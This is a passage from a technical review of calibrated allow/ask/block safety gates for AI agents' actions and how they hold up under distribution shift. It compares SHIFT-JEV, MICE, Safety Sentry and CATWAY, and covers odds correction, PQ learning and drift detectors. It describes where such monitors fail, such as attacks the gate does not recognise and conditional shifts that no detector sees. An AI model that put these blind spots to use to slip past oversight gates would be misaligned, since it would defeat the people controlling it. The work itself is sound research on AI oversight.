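3. compare the average estimate for old and new inputs within each bin, and
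4. train the classifier to reduce its usual loss plus the gaps between these averages, weighted by the share of new inputs in each bin.

The extra layer might estimate a probability of 0.99 for project edits and 0.79 for shared-configuration edits. The average estimate in the 0.95 bin would then be 0.95 for the old mix and 0.85 for the new one. The classifier can close this 0.10 gap by giving the two kinds of edit different scores. If the old data contained no shared-configuration edits, the layer's estimate for them would be a guess, and the penalty would depend on it.

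Dong and colleagues tested the method on three sets of digit images: MNIST and USPS (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They used each set in turn as the new domain and the other two as the old one. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on the new domain for four of the nine combinations.

| New domain and network | No correction | Temperature scaling | Importance weighting (TransCal) | ECL | Labels from the new domain |
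|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 27.3% | 27.7% | 26.9% | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| USPS, ResNet20 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 8.4% | 5.3% | 2.2% |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 61.9% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 21.5% | 1.0% |
| SVHN, DenseNet40 | 80.8% | 77.2% | 72.9% | 38.4% | 0.9% |

ECL removed between two fifths and two thirds of the calibration error in these rows and changed accuracy by at most about two percentage points. Temperature scaling on old data barely helped. But an ECE of 21.5% or 38.4% is far too high for a gate that allows actions at *p* = 0.98. Using labels from the new domain reduced it to about 1%.

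ECL also requires retraining the classifier, so it can't be used for a gate whose developers can only query the underlying model. It assumes that the probability of each label given an input stays the same. Dong and colleagues call changes in these probabilities "label shift" and exclude them, but they are conditional shift in the terms used above.

### Correcting the odds after label shift

Label shift changes the odds behind every *p* by the same factor, as in the earlier example, so the developers can correct *p* with arithmetic alone:

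new odds = old odds × (new odds of an acceptable action overall / old odds of an acceptable action overall)

If harmful actions rise from 2% to 10% of the total, the overall odds that an action is harmless fall from 49:1 to 9:1. The correction therefore multiplies each action's odds by 9/49, which lowers a *p* of 0.95 to about 0.78. This is equivalent to subtracting 1.69 from every logit.

The developers can also leave *p* uncorrected and move the thresholds instead. The gate should then allow actions when *p* is at least 0.996, up from 0.98, and block them when *p* is at most 0.58, up from 0.20.

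They still have to find the new share of harmful actions. A 2018 method known as BBSE infers it from the classifier's own decisions. Suppose a gate, used without asking, blocks 90% of harmful actions and 1% of acceptable ones on its calibration set. If the share of harmful actions is *h*, then

share blocked = 0.90*h* + 0.01(1 − *h*)

At *h* = 2% the gate blocks 2.8% of actions. If the blocked share in deployment rises to 9.9%, solving the equation gives *h* = 10%.

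This works only if the gate still catches 90% of harmful actions. If attackers find a method that the gate doesn't recognise, the blocked share hardly changes and the estimate stays near 2%. The correction can also make *p* less accurate after a covariate shift. If harmful actions became more common because the agent started using a risky service, the correction would also lower *p* for every file read, even though file reads are as safe as before.

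### New labels for conditional shift

Suppose the gate's input leaves out the ban described earlier on direct changes to the main version of the code. The agent proposes the same actions as before, so every importance weight is 1. The gate also returns the same decisions, so the blocked share stays the same and BBSE detects no change. Only a person who checks new cases against the new rule can discover that direct changes with *p* = 0.97 are no longer acceptable.

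Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well repair works after label shift and after conditional shift in *Available Guardrails*. Their classifier sorts requests to a virtual assistant by what the user wants, and abstains when its score is too low. The target is 90% precision, meaning 90% of accepted predictions are right. They trained five models and ran 30 repetitions with each.

The label-shift simulation raised the share of out-of-scope requests, which match none of the classifier's categories, above the 6.25% in the ordinary evaluation data. At 30%, the old thresholds gave a precision of only 75.3%. The conditional-shift simulation turned a fraction of the confident right answers into errors. The table shows the results after repair.

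| Shift | Repair | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% out of scope | Weights from the true frequencies | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% out of scope | Weights estimated by a classifier | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Conditional, severity 5% | New labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Conditional, severity 10% | New labels | None accepted | 0% |

Weights computed from the true frequencies met the target, but a company would rarely know those frequencies. Estimated weights missed the target by more than three points. New labels corrected for the milder conditional shift but cut coverage by roughly half. They couldn't correct for the more severe shift, probably because it turned a tenth of the confident right answers into errors, which leaves an error rate of around 10% even at the strictest threshold.

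Certifying a new threshold takes many more labels when the true error rate is close to the limit. Priye and colleagues calculate how many accepted cases a developer needs for an 80% chance of certifying that the error rate is below 10%. With a true error rate of 5%, a single group needs 179 cases. Certifying fifty groups at once takes 450 cases per group at a true error rate of 5% and 13,407 at 9%. A shift that raises the error rate but keeps it below the limit can therefore require more labels than developers can collect.

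Some gates also have low coverage even before the inputs change. Priye and colleagues certified a gate for the tool calls of Qwen2.5-14B, a language model that got 83% of them right. Without any shift, the gate could accept 79% of calls at a precision of 80%, but only 17% at 90%.

### How slowly a monitor notices

Developers can watch for conditional shift by labelling a random sample of the cases the gate decides. Priye and colleagues tested a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic and checked two signals at each of 40 checkpoints. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a conditional shift of 2.5% severity only 11.3% of the time.

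As a rough example, suppose the error rate among decided cases rises from 5% to 7.5%. A single test with a 5% chance of a false alarm needs about 540 labelled cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Checking two signals at 40 checkpoints takes 80 tests, and dividing the 5% false-alarm chance among them raises the requirement to about 1,370 labelled cases. If people label one decided case in twenty, the gate will have decided more than 27,000 actions by the time they have labelled that many.

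Labelling the actions with the worst possible consequences first would protect better against errors on those actions. But the developers would then have to correct for the uneven sampling before estimating the overall error rate.

### What theory permits under arbitrary shift

Each repair so far assumes something about the shift. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) allows the new inputs to be anything. The old labels may then carry no information about the new inputs, so no guarantee is possible for a classifier that must label every input. A guarantee becomes possible if the classifier can abstain, provided that the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same.

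Goldwasser and colleagues introduced *PQ learning* in 2020, with P for the old distribution and Q for the new one. The learner receives labelled cases from P and unlabelled cases from Q. It must rarely decide a case from Q wrongly and rarely abstain on a case from P. The second requirement rules out a classifier that always abstains.

PQ learning abstains on some inputs from Q to meet its guarantee, but it doesn't directly limit how many. The abstention rate on Q can exceed the rate on P by at most the *total variation distance* between them, which is the share of one distribution that doesn't overlap with the other. The 80/20 and 30/70 mixes have 30% project edits and 20% shared-configuration edits in common, so they overlap by 50% and the distance is 0.5. A gate that asks about 1% of actions in the old mix could therefore ask about up to 51% in the new one.

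Kalai and Kanade instead give each abstention a cost *c*, with an error costing 1, and minimise the total. Their method considers every rule that fits all the old labels. It then chooses where to abstain so that the largest loss under any of these rules is as small as possible. If all the rules that fit the old data agree that reading a file is acceptable, the gate can decide file reads. If they disagree about calls to a new service, the gate should ask about those. The expected loss is at most

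*c* × distance + 2*d* log₂(3*n*) / *n*

where *n* is the number of labelled cases (and of unlabelled ones) and *d* measures how flexible the set of possible rules is. The first term is the price of the shift. If 10% of the new actions call a service that was absent from the old data and everything else is unchanged, the distance is 0.1. With *c* = 0.1, the first term is 0.01, which is the cost of asking about exactly those actions. The method achieves this without knowing in advance which actions are new.

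Kalai and Kanade also prove a tighter bound for new inputs that appeared in the old data, but less often. If no input becomes more than *k* times as common, the tighter bound drops the first term and multiplies the second by *k*. In the edits example, *k* is 3.5. With *c* = 0.1, *d* = 10 and *n* = 100,000, the original bound is 0.054 and the tighter one is 0.013. Enough old labels can therefore replace questions, but only for kinds of action that the old data contained.

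The same guarantee holds when an adversary replaces some of the test inputs. The first term is then *c* times the share of inputs replaced.

These results assume noise-free labels and a true rule that belongs to the set of rules being considered. Neither assumption is likely to hold for a gate whose labellers disagree. The bounds also describe worst cases, so they are more useful for showing what a gate must give up than for predicting how often it will ask.

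*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to sequences of actions, which is closer to an agent's session. The learner is given an expert's states and actions in the old environment but only the expert's states in the new one. It follows one policy that fits the expert's old actions, and at each step compares it with a small set of other policies that also fit those actions. It stops as soon as one of the other policies chooses a different action.

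If each step were treated as a separate PQ problem, the number of recorded sessions needed would grow with the square of the session's length. Goel and colleagues prove that checking whole sessions removes this dependence for deterministic policies if the total penalty in a session has a fixed limit. But developers would need records of the same expert working in the new environment, and those rarely exist for a task that a company has just given to an agent.

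### SHIFT-JEV: a risk score with certified thresholds

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, combine abstention, drift detection and retraining in one system and test which parts matter. A language model chooses from a numbered list of options, such as the topics of a news article, and the system decides whether to accept the choice or abstain. The system doesn't check an agent's actions.

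The experiments used Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, each fine-tuned three times on four familiar tasks and then evaluated on nine shifted test sets. Three test sets covered new domains, including bank customers' messages with 77 possible topics. Two changed the label frequencies, one added requests that fit none of the options, and three reordered, reworded or added to the options.

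Fine-tuning on the familiar tasks, followed by temperature scaling, improved calibration on the shifted sets as well. The table gives the average ECE.

| Model | Data | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned and temperature-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Familiar | 0.178 | 0.061 | 0.018 |
| 0.6B | Shifted | 0.289 | 0.126 | 0.087 |
| 4B | Familiar | 0.084 | 0.033 | 0.038 |
| 4B | Shifted | 0.182 | 0.126 | 0.078 |

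Temperature scaling on familiar data helped here, unlike in Lehmann and colleagues' test on cloudy photographs. But a lower ECE did not make the model more useful on every set. On the bank messages, the smaller model became less confident and its ECE fell from 0.472 to 0.108, but its accuracy only rose from 18.4% to 19.2%.

Saeed and colleagues train a small model to estimate the risk that an answer is wrong, and use that estimate to decide when to abstain. The risk model's inputs include the top probability, the margin, the entropy and the number of options. Another input, a format signal, measures how much probability the language model puts on valid option numbers. For the smaller language model, they also use a consistency signal, which measures whether the answer changes when the options are reordered. The risk model learns from the familiar tasks and from two "proxy" shifts, tasks that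 don't appear in the tests.

They fit the risk score and propose thresholds on half of the calibration data, then certify a threshold on the other half using fixed-sequence Learn-then-Test. The target is at most 10% errors among accepted answers, with 90% confidence.

The full system also routes inputs by *drift*, the distance between an input's internal representation and those of its nearest neighbours in the familiar data. Inputs close to the familiar data get the threshold certified on that data, while inputs far from it get the stricter of that threshold and the one certified on the proxy shifts.

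The next table shows how many of 27 tests (nine shifted sets with three training runs each) had an error rate above 10%. "Pooled" thresholds come from familiar and proxy data together. The "full score" includes the format and consistency signals.

| Rule | 0.6B: violations | 0.6B: coverage | 4B: violations | 4B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability, pooled | 15 | 43.4% | 5 | 55.5% |
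| Conformal sets | 14 | 53.6% | 9 | 73.8% |
| Uncertainty score, pooled | 5 | 37.9% | 3 | 55.8% |
| Uncertainty score, familiar data only | 4 | 35.4% | 6 | 61.2% |
| Full score, pooled | 8 | 39.1% | 3 | 55.9% |
| Full score, familiar data only | 4 | 33.3% | 6 | 60.4% |
| Full score with routing (SHIFT-JEV) | 4 | 33.3% | 6 | 60.1% |
| Full score, stricter threshold for every input | 3 | 32.8% | 2 | 52.7% |
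| Score that includes drift | 4 | 27.5% | 9 | 63.5% |
| Energy, or drift alone | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

If the 90% guarantee held on the shifted sets, each certified threshold would exceed the target error rate in at most 10% of tests, or 2.7 of 27 on average. Top probability on the smaller model had more than five times that many violations. SHIFT-JEV had four violations on one model and six on the other. Only applying the stricter threshold to every input came close to 2.7 on both models, but Saeed and colleagues found this rule while analysing the results, so it needs a test on new data. The benchmark of 2.7 doesn't apply to the conformal sets, because they don't guarantee a limit on errors among accepted answers.

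The comparison with 2.7 is rough, because the 27 tests aren't independent. All nine sets in a training run share one or two thresholds, so one unlucky threshold can cause several violations. SHIFT-JEV's six violations on the larger model were split one, none and five across the three runs. The violation counts also make the rules look safer than they are, because a rule that accepts no answers on a test set can't violate the target there. SHIFT-JEV accepted almost none of the bank messages.

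### The parts that made no difference

Drift routing had almost no effect. At the 10% target, the full score had the same number of violations with and without it, because the threshold from the proxy shifts was rarely stricter than the one from familiar data. Including drift in the risk score increased violations on the larger model from six to nine. Distance from familiar data predicted errors poorly, since some unfamiliar inputs were easy and some familiar-looking questions got confident wrong answers.

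The format signal didn't help either. Without it, the smaller model had one violation instead of four, and coverage fell only from 33.3% to 30.3%.

The learned uncertainty score and the top probability also ranked errors about equally well, but with the same certification on the smaller model, the learned score had 5 violations and the top probability had 15. Saeed and colleagues suggest that one threshold on the top probability doesn't carry over between tasks with 4 options and tasks with 77. The learned score takes the number of options into account, so the same threshold has a more similar meaning on both. A gate whose agents use very different tools could have the same problem.

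The advantage depended on fine-tuning. On Phi-4-mini, a language model tested without fine-tuning, using the top probability with a pooled threshold produced no violations at the 10% target.

Tightening the target error rate to 5% mostly stopped SHIFT-JEV from answering. Its coverage of the shifted sets was zero on the smaller model and 1.4% on the larger. The half of the familiar data used for certification had only 400 cases, and certifying 5% required an observed error rate below about 2% to 3% among the accepted cases. An operator who saw only that SHIFT-JEV had no violations at 5% would not know that it had answered almost no cases.

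### Detecting a shift in the stream of decisions

Saeed and colleagues also monitor the stream of cases as it arrives. One of their detectors, CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far a signal is above its normal level:

total = max(0, previous total + standardised signal − allowance)

Suppose the signal is drift and the allowance is 0.5. On familiar inputs, the standardised signal averages 0 and the total keeps returning to 0. If a new domain raises the average to 2, the total grows by about 1.5 per case and reaches an alarm level of 12 after about eight cases.

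Another detector compares the predicted labels in a window of 50 cases with their usual frequencies. If a gate normally returns 35 allows, 10 asks and 5 blocks in 50 actions but now returns 28, 10 and 12, the chi-squared statistic is

(28 − 35)²/35 + (10 − 10)²/10 + (12 − 5)²/5 = 11.2

This statistic exceeds 6 by chance in about 5% of windows. A detector that checks many windows needs a higher alarm level, which Saeed and colleagues set by simulation.

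The detectors ran on streams of 200 familiar cases followed by 200 shifted ones. Each cell gives the share of streams with an alarm, first for the smaller model and then for the larger one.

| Detector | New domain | Requests that fit no option | Changed label frequencies | Changed options | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on drift | 97%, 98% | 98%, 98% | 0%, 0% | 1%, 0% | 6%, 5% |
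| CUSUM on the risk score | 99%, 97% | 100%, 98% | 0%, 0% | 36%, 20% | 7%, 3% |
| Predicted labels | 97%, 94% | 94%, 98% | 95%, 99% | 70%, 64% | 6%, 10% |

CUSUM detected new domains within about a dozen cases but missed changes in label frequencies, because each input still resembled earlier ones. The predicted-label test detected those changes after about 36 cases. If this test raises an alarm while input drift stays normal, the cause is therefore probably label shift, for which the odds correction may be enough. None of these methods can detect a pure conditional shift, because it changes neither the inputs nor the predictions.

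After an alarm, SHIFT-JEV uses its stricter threshold for every input. The table compares SHIFT-JEV with a system that uses the uncertainty score and a fixed, pooled threshold. The two systems also use different scores, so the change of threshold may not explain the whole difference in their results.

| Shifted set and model | Coverage, fixed threshold | Coverage, SHIFT-JEV | Streams above 10% errors, fixed threshold | Streams above 10% errors, SHIFT-JEV |
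|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 0.6B | 18.2% | 9.2% | 98% | 44% |
| MMLU, 4B | 66.5% | 59.3% | 100% | 84% |
| News with 100:1 label imbalance, 4B | 93.5% | 86.3% | 20% | 0% |
| Half the requests fit no option, 0.6B | 14.0% | 4.6% | 20% | 38% |

The fallback worked well on the news articles. On MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, many wrong answers had low risk scores, so most of the larger model's streams still exceeded the limit. In the last row, the stricter threshold rejected two thirds of the previously accepted answers without making the rest safer. A cautious threshold reduces errors only if the score still separates right answers from wrong ones, so a gate also needs a mode in which it asks about every action.

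Saeed and colleagues then retrained the models on 300 labelled cases from each of several new domains and used another 160 to certify a new threshold for each. On the set of requests where half fit no option, the old thresholds accepted no answers even after retraining. The new thresholds accepted 44.5% on the smaller model and 67.0% on the larger, with error rates of 4.5% and 3.5%. On the bank messages, where the retrained models were right only 56% and 68% of the time, they could not certify a threshold with 160 labels.

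## Allow, ask or block gates tested on new domains

SHIFT-JEV checks answers, whereas three other systems assess tool calls or instructions to robots. Their developers tested each one on tools or settings absent from its training data. All three rely on probabilities from a language model but obtain them in different ways.

### Where a language model's probability comes from

A gate can ask a language model whether an action is acceptable and read the probability of the answer token. This takes one run of the model, or one *generation*, but many commercial models don't provide token probabilities. Only one of the six model configurations in Derner's tests of CATWAY returned usable probabilities. If the output is a whole tool call, its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Ten tokens at 0.98 each give 0.82, and twenty give 0.67, so a long call can have a low probability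 even if it is right.

A gate can take a vote with any model by running it ten times and counting the answers. In Derner's tests, all ten answers agreed on 74% to 98% of the instructions, depending on the configuration, so the vote often couldn't separate easy cases from hard ones. The gate can also have the model write its probabilities as numbers, which takes one generation instead of ten.

*Fusion* combines several of these signals. CATWAY combines a vote among ten answers with three scores between 0 and 1. The model writes all three scores in a single answer to rate how ambiguous, infeasible and risky an instruction is. A logistic regression learns from labelled instructions how much to weight each signal. A unanimous vote of "clear" can then lead to a lower probability if the ambiguity score is 0.6 than if it is 0.1.

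The table compares these sources on household instructions, with results averaged over the six configurations. Derner tested each estimate on instructions he had not used to fit it. The Brier score here sums the squared errors for four possible labels, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

| Source | Generations | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 10 | 0.402 | 0.189 |
| Stated probabilities | 1 | 0.389 | 0.190 |
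| Stated probabilities and scores | 2 | 0.328 | 0.169 |
| Vote and scores (CATWAY) | 11 | 0.309 | 0.165 |

Adding the scores helped more than replacing one stated answer with ten votes. But on TRUST-NAV, a set of smart-home instructions from other researchers, CATWAY's probabilities were no better calibrated than the stated ones.

### MICE: confidence from inside the model

*MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chance that a language model's tool call is right. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and its output comes from the last one. MICE also decodes a preliminary version of the tool call from each earlier layer and measures its similarity to the final call. A small classifier makes the estimate from these similarities and the call's token probability. The researchers expected a call that developed gradually across the layers to be more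 trustworthy than one that changed abruptly in the last few.

The experiment tested three Llama models on 750 requests involving 50 APIs, which are services a program can call. A tool call counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference answer.

They also scored each estimator by its *expected tool-calling utility*. Running a right call earns 1, running a wrong one loses *L*, and not running a call earns 0. The best rule is to run the call if its probability of being right is above

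*L* / (1 + *L*)

This gives thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for losses of 1/9, 1 and 9. MICE has only one threshold because it never asks.

The table shows the results for Llama3-8B with a loss of 9. The calibration error is a version of the ECE that uses smoothing instead of bins.

| Estimator | Calibration error | Utility per call |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.184 | −0.323 |
| Token probability, recalibrated | 0.041 | 0.000 |
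| MICE (random forest) | 0.040 | 0.024 |

Recalibration prevented the losses, but its utility of 0 is no better than never running a call. MICE had almost the same calibration error but a higher utility, because it could identify some calls that were very likely to be right. The gain was still small compared with a perfect estimator, which would have a utility of about 0.42 whatever the loss. This figure is inferred from the results with a loss of 1/9, where several estimators had a utility of 0.356, which matches running every call at an accuracy of about 42%. With a loss of 9, the gain over recalibration was statistically significant for the two larger models but not for the smallest.

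To test MICE on unfamiliar tools, Subramani and colleagues left one API at a time out of the training data and tested on that API. On Llama3-8B, the random forest's calibration error rose from 0.040 to 0.065, and its average utility over all thresholds fell from 0.144 to 0.096. It then performed statistically indistinguishably from recalibrated token probabilities fitted with data from every API. The calibration error of a simpler version of MICE, based on logistic regression, barely changed, at 0.036 compared with 0.037. MICE's probabilities stayed fairly accurate on new APIs, but the advantage from using the model's internal layers disappeared. All 50 APIs came from one synthetic data set, so a new company's tools would probably be a harder test.

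MICE needs access to a model's internal layers, so it can't be used with many commercial models. But it doesn't need many labels. The random forest did better with 300 labelled calls than one of the recalibration methods did with 1,500.

### Safety Sentry: one threshold between allow and ask

Safety Sentry, the gate by Chen and colleagues, uses answer tokens and can allow, ask or block. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on 7,767 labelled steps and tested it on 1,436 others. About half the steps came from eight business services that the researchers ran, including a code host, a password manager and a patient record system. The rest came from five public benchmarks. The researchers checked every label in the test set and report 92% human agreement.

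They added three tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for each decision. The gate then applies three rules in order:

1. If "block" has the highest probability, block the action.
2. Otherwise, compute *q* = P(allow) / [P(allow) + P(ask)].
3. Allow the action if *q* is at least the threshold, and ask if it is lower.

Suppose the probabilities of allow, ask and block are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Then *q* is 0.67, so the gate asks at a threshold of 0.68 and allows the action at a threshold of 0.65. An operator who wants fewer questions can lower the threshold without retraining the gate, and every blocked action stays blocked.

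But fixing the blocks this way also removes the probability of "block" from the choice between allowing and asking. If the probabilities of "allow", "ask" and "block" are 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45, *q* is 0.91 and the gate allows the action. If the probability of "block" is accurate and a false allow costs 50, allowing the action costs at least 22.5 on average, compared with 1 for a question. With the two thresholds derived earlier from costs, the gate would not allow this action.

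Chen and colleagues then tested the gate on 198 steps from Mailu, the email server they had kept out of training. Needless questions are the share of actions labelled "allow" that the gate asks about, and missed questions are the share of actions labelled "ask" that it allows.

| Measure | Familiar data | Mailu |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 85.4% |
| Harmful actions blocked | 92.7% | 93.5% |
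| Needless questions | 5.1% | 16.5% |
| Missed questions | 5.0% | 7.7% |

The researchers claim that the boundaries between the three decisions remain stable under distribution shift. The figures support this for harmful actions, but not for the boundary between allowing and asking, where the rate of needless questions more than tripled. The percentages correspond to 16 needless questions about 97 actions, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 25%, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The gate failed to ask in 3 of the 39 cases that needed a question, too few to determine whether that rate changed.

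Two large commercial models without this training did better on Mailu than on the familiar data. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 72.7% to 80.8% and GPT-5.5 from 69.8% to 76.3%, so Safety Sentry's lead over the better of them shrank from 18 points to less than 5. Small models did not consistently improve. Qwen3.5-4B, the model that Safety Sentry was built on, stayed at 52.0%, and Llama-3.2-3B fell from 44.9% to 31.3%. It is therefore unclear from these results whether Mailu was easier or harder than the familiar data.

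Another problem with the model comparison is that two models' rates on Mailu fit different label counts. Safety Sentry's rates fit a test set with 97 "allow", 39 "ask" and 62 "block" labels, while those of Ministral-3B, one of the small models in the comparison, fit 78, 51 and 69. Both sets of counts total 198, but they should be identical if the models were scored on the same labels.

Chen and colleagues used the test set to choose the threshold of 0.68. When they used development data instead, they chose 0.65, and accuracy barely changed on either familiar data or Mailu. Choosing the threshold on the test set therefore doesn't explain the high accuracy.

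### What Safety Sentry leaves unmeasured

Chen and colleagues report no ECE, Brier score, log loss or reliability diagram, so their results don't show whether an action with *q* = 0.9 has a 90% chance of deserving "allow" over "ask". They use "calibration" to mean choosing a threshold rather than matching probabilities to outcomes.

They also found the best threshold for three of the services: 0.78 for the password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a ticketing system. They connect the higher thresholds with higher risk, but they chose each one to minimise the sum of the needless and missed question rates, which ignores how harmful each kind of error is. For a calibrated gate, the best threshold by this measure is the share of "allow" labels among the actions labelled "allow" or "ask", so 0.78 would fit a service where that share is 78%. The differences could therefore come from the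 mix of labels or from poor calibration, and the researchers can't attribute them to risk without checking both. Whatever the cause, finding the best threshold for a service requires labels from that service.

The threshold affects only the choice between allowing and asking, so changing it cannot correct errors where the gate should have blocked an action. On Mailu, an agent proposed an email address that would forward all-staff messages to an outside company. The correct label was "block", but the gate gave "ask" a probability of 0.977 and "block" 0.005.

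TapGuard (Xin, 2026), a gate for phone agents, can execute an action, ask for confirmation or block it. According to Derner, it corrects a classifier's probabilities with temperature scaling, compares the result with a confidence threshold, and uses fixed rules as a safeguard. Derner adds that TapGuard's tests held out instruction templates and task categories from a single benchmark, which is a smaller change than moving to another app or service. CORA, the phone gate by Feng and colleagues, uses conformal risk control to limit harmful executed actions instead of calibrating a probability.

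### CATWAY: costs for four kinds of instruction

CATWAY derives its decisions from costs, as in the earlier example, but distinguishes four conditions instead of two. An instruction can be clear, ambiguous, infeasible because the robot lacks something it needs, or unsafe because it breaks a safety rule or comes from someone without authority. Derner chose these costs:

| Decision | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
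|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Block | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Let *c*, *a*, *i* and *u* be the probabilities of the four conditions. The expected costs are

- allow: 5*a* + 3*i* + 20*u*
- ask: *c* + *i* + 2*u*
- block: 4*c* + 3*a*

Comparing them shows that the gate allows the instruction if *c* > 5*a* + 2*i* + 18*u*, blocks it if 4*i* + 5*u* > 3, and otherwise asks. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the gate allows it when *c* is above 18/19, or about 0.95, and blocks it when *u* is above 0.6. If it can only be clear or ambiguous, the gate never blocks it.

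The next table applies the rule to three invented instructions.

| *c* | *a* | *i* | *u* | Cost of allowing | Cost of asking | Cost of blocking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 3.75 | Allow |
| 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.21 | 1.02 | 3.69 | Ask |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 14.40 | 1.65 | 0.95 | Block |

A gate with a single *p* would treat the first two instructions alike because they are equally likely to be clear, even though the second is five times as likely to be unsafe.

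### From household instructions to new robots

Derner fitted CATWAY on 432 household instructions and then froze it, so that no label from a new domain could influence it. He tested it on three sets:

- 441 other household instructions.
- 181 instructions for two new robots, an arm that assembles parts in a factory cell and a delivery robot in a research building. He wrote each task in a clear, an ambiguous, an infeasible and an unsafe version.
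- 198 instructions from TRUST-NAV, none of them unsafe.

He used three small models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, each with and without a short reasoning step.

Some baselines use the model directly. The direct prompt asks the model for a decision, and the cost-aware prompt also lists the costs. The unguarded agent writes a plan, and the plan's first step counts as the decision. A variant adds a program that checks the plan for rule violations. Other baselines use fixed rules or thresholds, including the gate published with TRUST-NAV and the conformal rule from KnowNo. The table gives the mean cost per instruction over the six configurations.

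| Gate or baseline | Generations | Household | New robots | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| CATWAY-Lite (stated probabilities and scores) | 2 | 0.325 | 0.073 | 0.126 |
| Conformal sets | 10 | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Threshold on top probability | 10 | 0.367 | 0.077 | 0.117 |
| Fuzzy rules on the three scores | 1 | 0.382 | 0.183 | 0.117 |
| Three yes/no questions | 3 | 0.477 | 0.397 | 0.313 |
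| TRUST-NAV gate | 1 | 0.601 | 0.171 | 0.193 |
| Direct prompt | 1 | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |
| Cost-aware prompt | 1 | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Unguarded agent | 1 | 0.816 | 0.364 | 0.292 |
| Agent with plan checker | 1 | 0.828 | 0.364 | 0.292 |

Derner compared CATWAY with the direct prompt, the cost-aware prompt and the unguarded agent in each of six configurations, which gives 18 comparisons per test set. CATWAY's cost was significantly lower in all 18 comparisons on household instructions, in 9 on the new robots and in 10 on TRUST-NAV, and it was never significantly higher. The cost-aware prompt was the hardest of the three to beat. Outside the household set, CATWAY's cost was significantly lower than that prompt's in only two of six configurations on each test set.

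These baselines used no labelled instructions, so gates fitted on the same 432 instructions are a fairer comparison. On the new robots and TRUST-NAV, CATWAY did not differ significantly from the conformal sets or the threshold on top probability. The evidence is therefore stronger for using a fitted gate in a new domain than for using CATWAY in particular.

The instructions for the new robots were easier and had a different mix, so the lower costs there don't show that CATWAY improved. The vote identified 93% to 99% of the conditions correctly, compared with 82% to 95% on household instructions, and 24% of the instructions were clear, compared with 41%. When Derner recalculated the results for the new robots with the household mix, CATWAY's total advantage over the three direct baselines shrank by 27%, but CATWAY still did better in all 18 comparisons.

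CATWAY achieved its lower cost partly by asking more often. It responded with a question to about 29% of household instructions and carried out 72% of the clear ones, while the direct prompt responded with a question to about 23% and carried out 92% of the clear ones.

### No unsafe instruction executed

CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in any configuration, even after a scripted person insisted. The 95% upper bound on the true rate of executing unsafe instructions is therefore 2.1% for each configuration. For the new robots alone, the bound is 6.3%, because only 46 of the instructions were for them.

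The result also doesn't distinguish CATWAY from simpler gates. The conformal sets and the TRUST-NAV gate executed no unsafe instructions either. In its first decisions, the cost-aware prompt executed four out of 852 across the six configurations, which is not significantly different from zero.

### When a unanimous vote leaves one threshold

The cost rule can fail badly if its probabilities come only from a vote. Suppose all ten answers are "clear". Using the raw shares would give the other conditions a probability of zero, so Derner adds a small number ν, a *pseudo-count*, to the votes for each condition:

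probability of a condition = (its votes + ν) / (10 + 4ν)

He chooses ν by maximising the likelihood of the calibration labels. After a unanimous vote for "clear", the expected cost of asking is exactly 1, and the expected cost of allowing is

28ν / (10 + 4ν)

Allowing has a lower expected loss than asking only if ν is below 5/12, or about 0.417. The gate therefore allows every instruction with such a vote if ν is below that threshold and asks about all of them if ν is above it. Calibration affects these decisions only by determining which side of the threshold ν falls on.

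For Gemma without reasoning, for example, ν was 0.447, so the expected cost of allowing was 1.06 and the gate asked about every unanimous "clear" vote. Asking was defensible on household instructions, where 38 of 199 such votes were wrong, but unnecessary on the new robots, where all 42 were right. The vote-only gate's cost on the new robots was 0.271 per instruction, compared with 0.094 for the direct prompt and 0.028 for CATWAY. It would have been 0.039 if ν had been 0.398, the next lower value that Derner tried.

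Chance in the calibration data can therefore determine whether the gate works. Derner resampled the household instructions 2,000 times and refitted ν each time. ν was above the threshold in 97% of the samples for Haiku without reasoning, 51% for Gemma, 41% for Luna and none for the three configurations with reasoning. CATWAY avoids the problem because its scores can give different probabilities to instructions with the same vote. The conformal rule also avoids it on new domains, but had a higher cost on household instructions.

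### Limits of the CATWAY tests

All the models were small, and the tests covered decisions about written instructions that no robot carried out. Derner alone checked the labels. He judged 608 instructions before seeing the intended answers, and he agreed with the intended answer for almost all the instructions for the new robots. But those instructions were drafted by Claude Opus 5.5, which belongs to the same family as one of the models he tested.

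Derner selected CATWAY from 120 variants with a fixed rule that used only the calibration data. But he defined the variants and the rule after seeing test results, so those results may have influenced which options he included. A test on a new domain with the whole procedure fixed in advance would be stronger evidence.

### What transferred and what needed local labels

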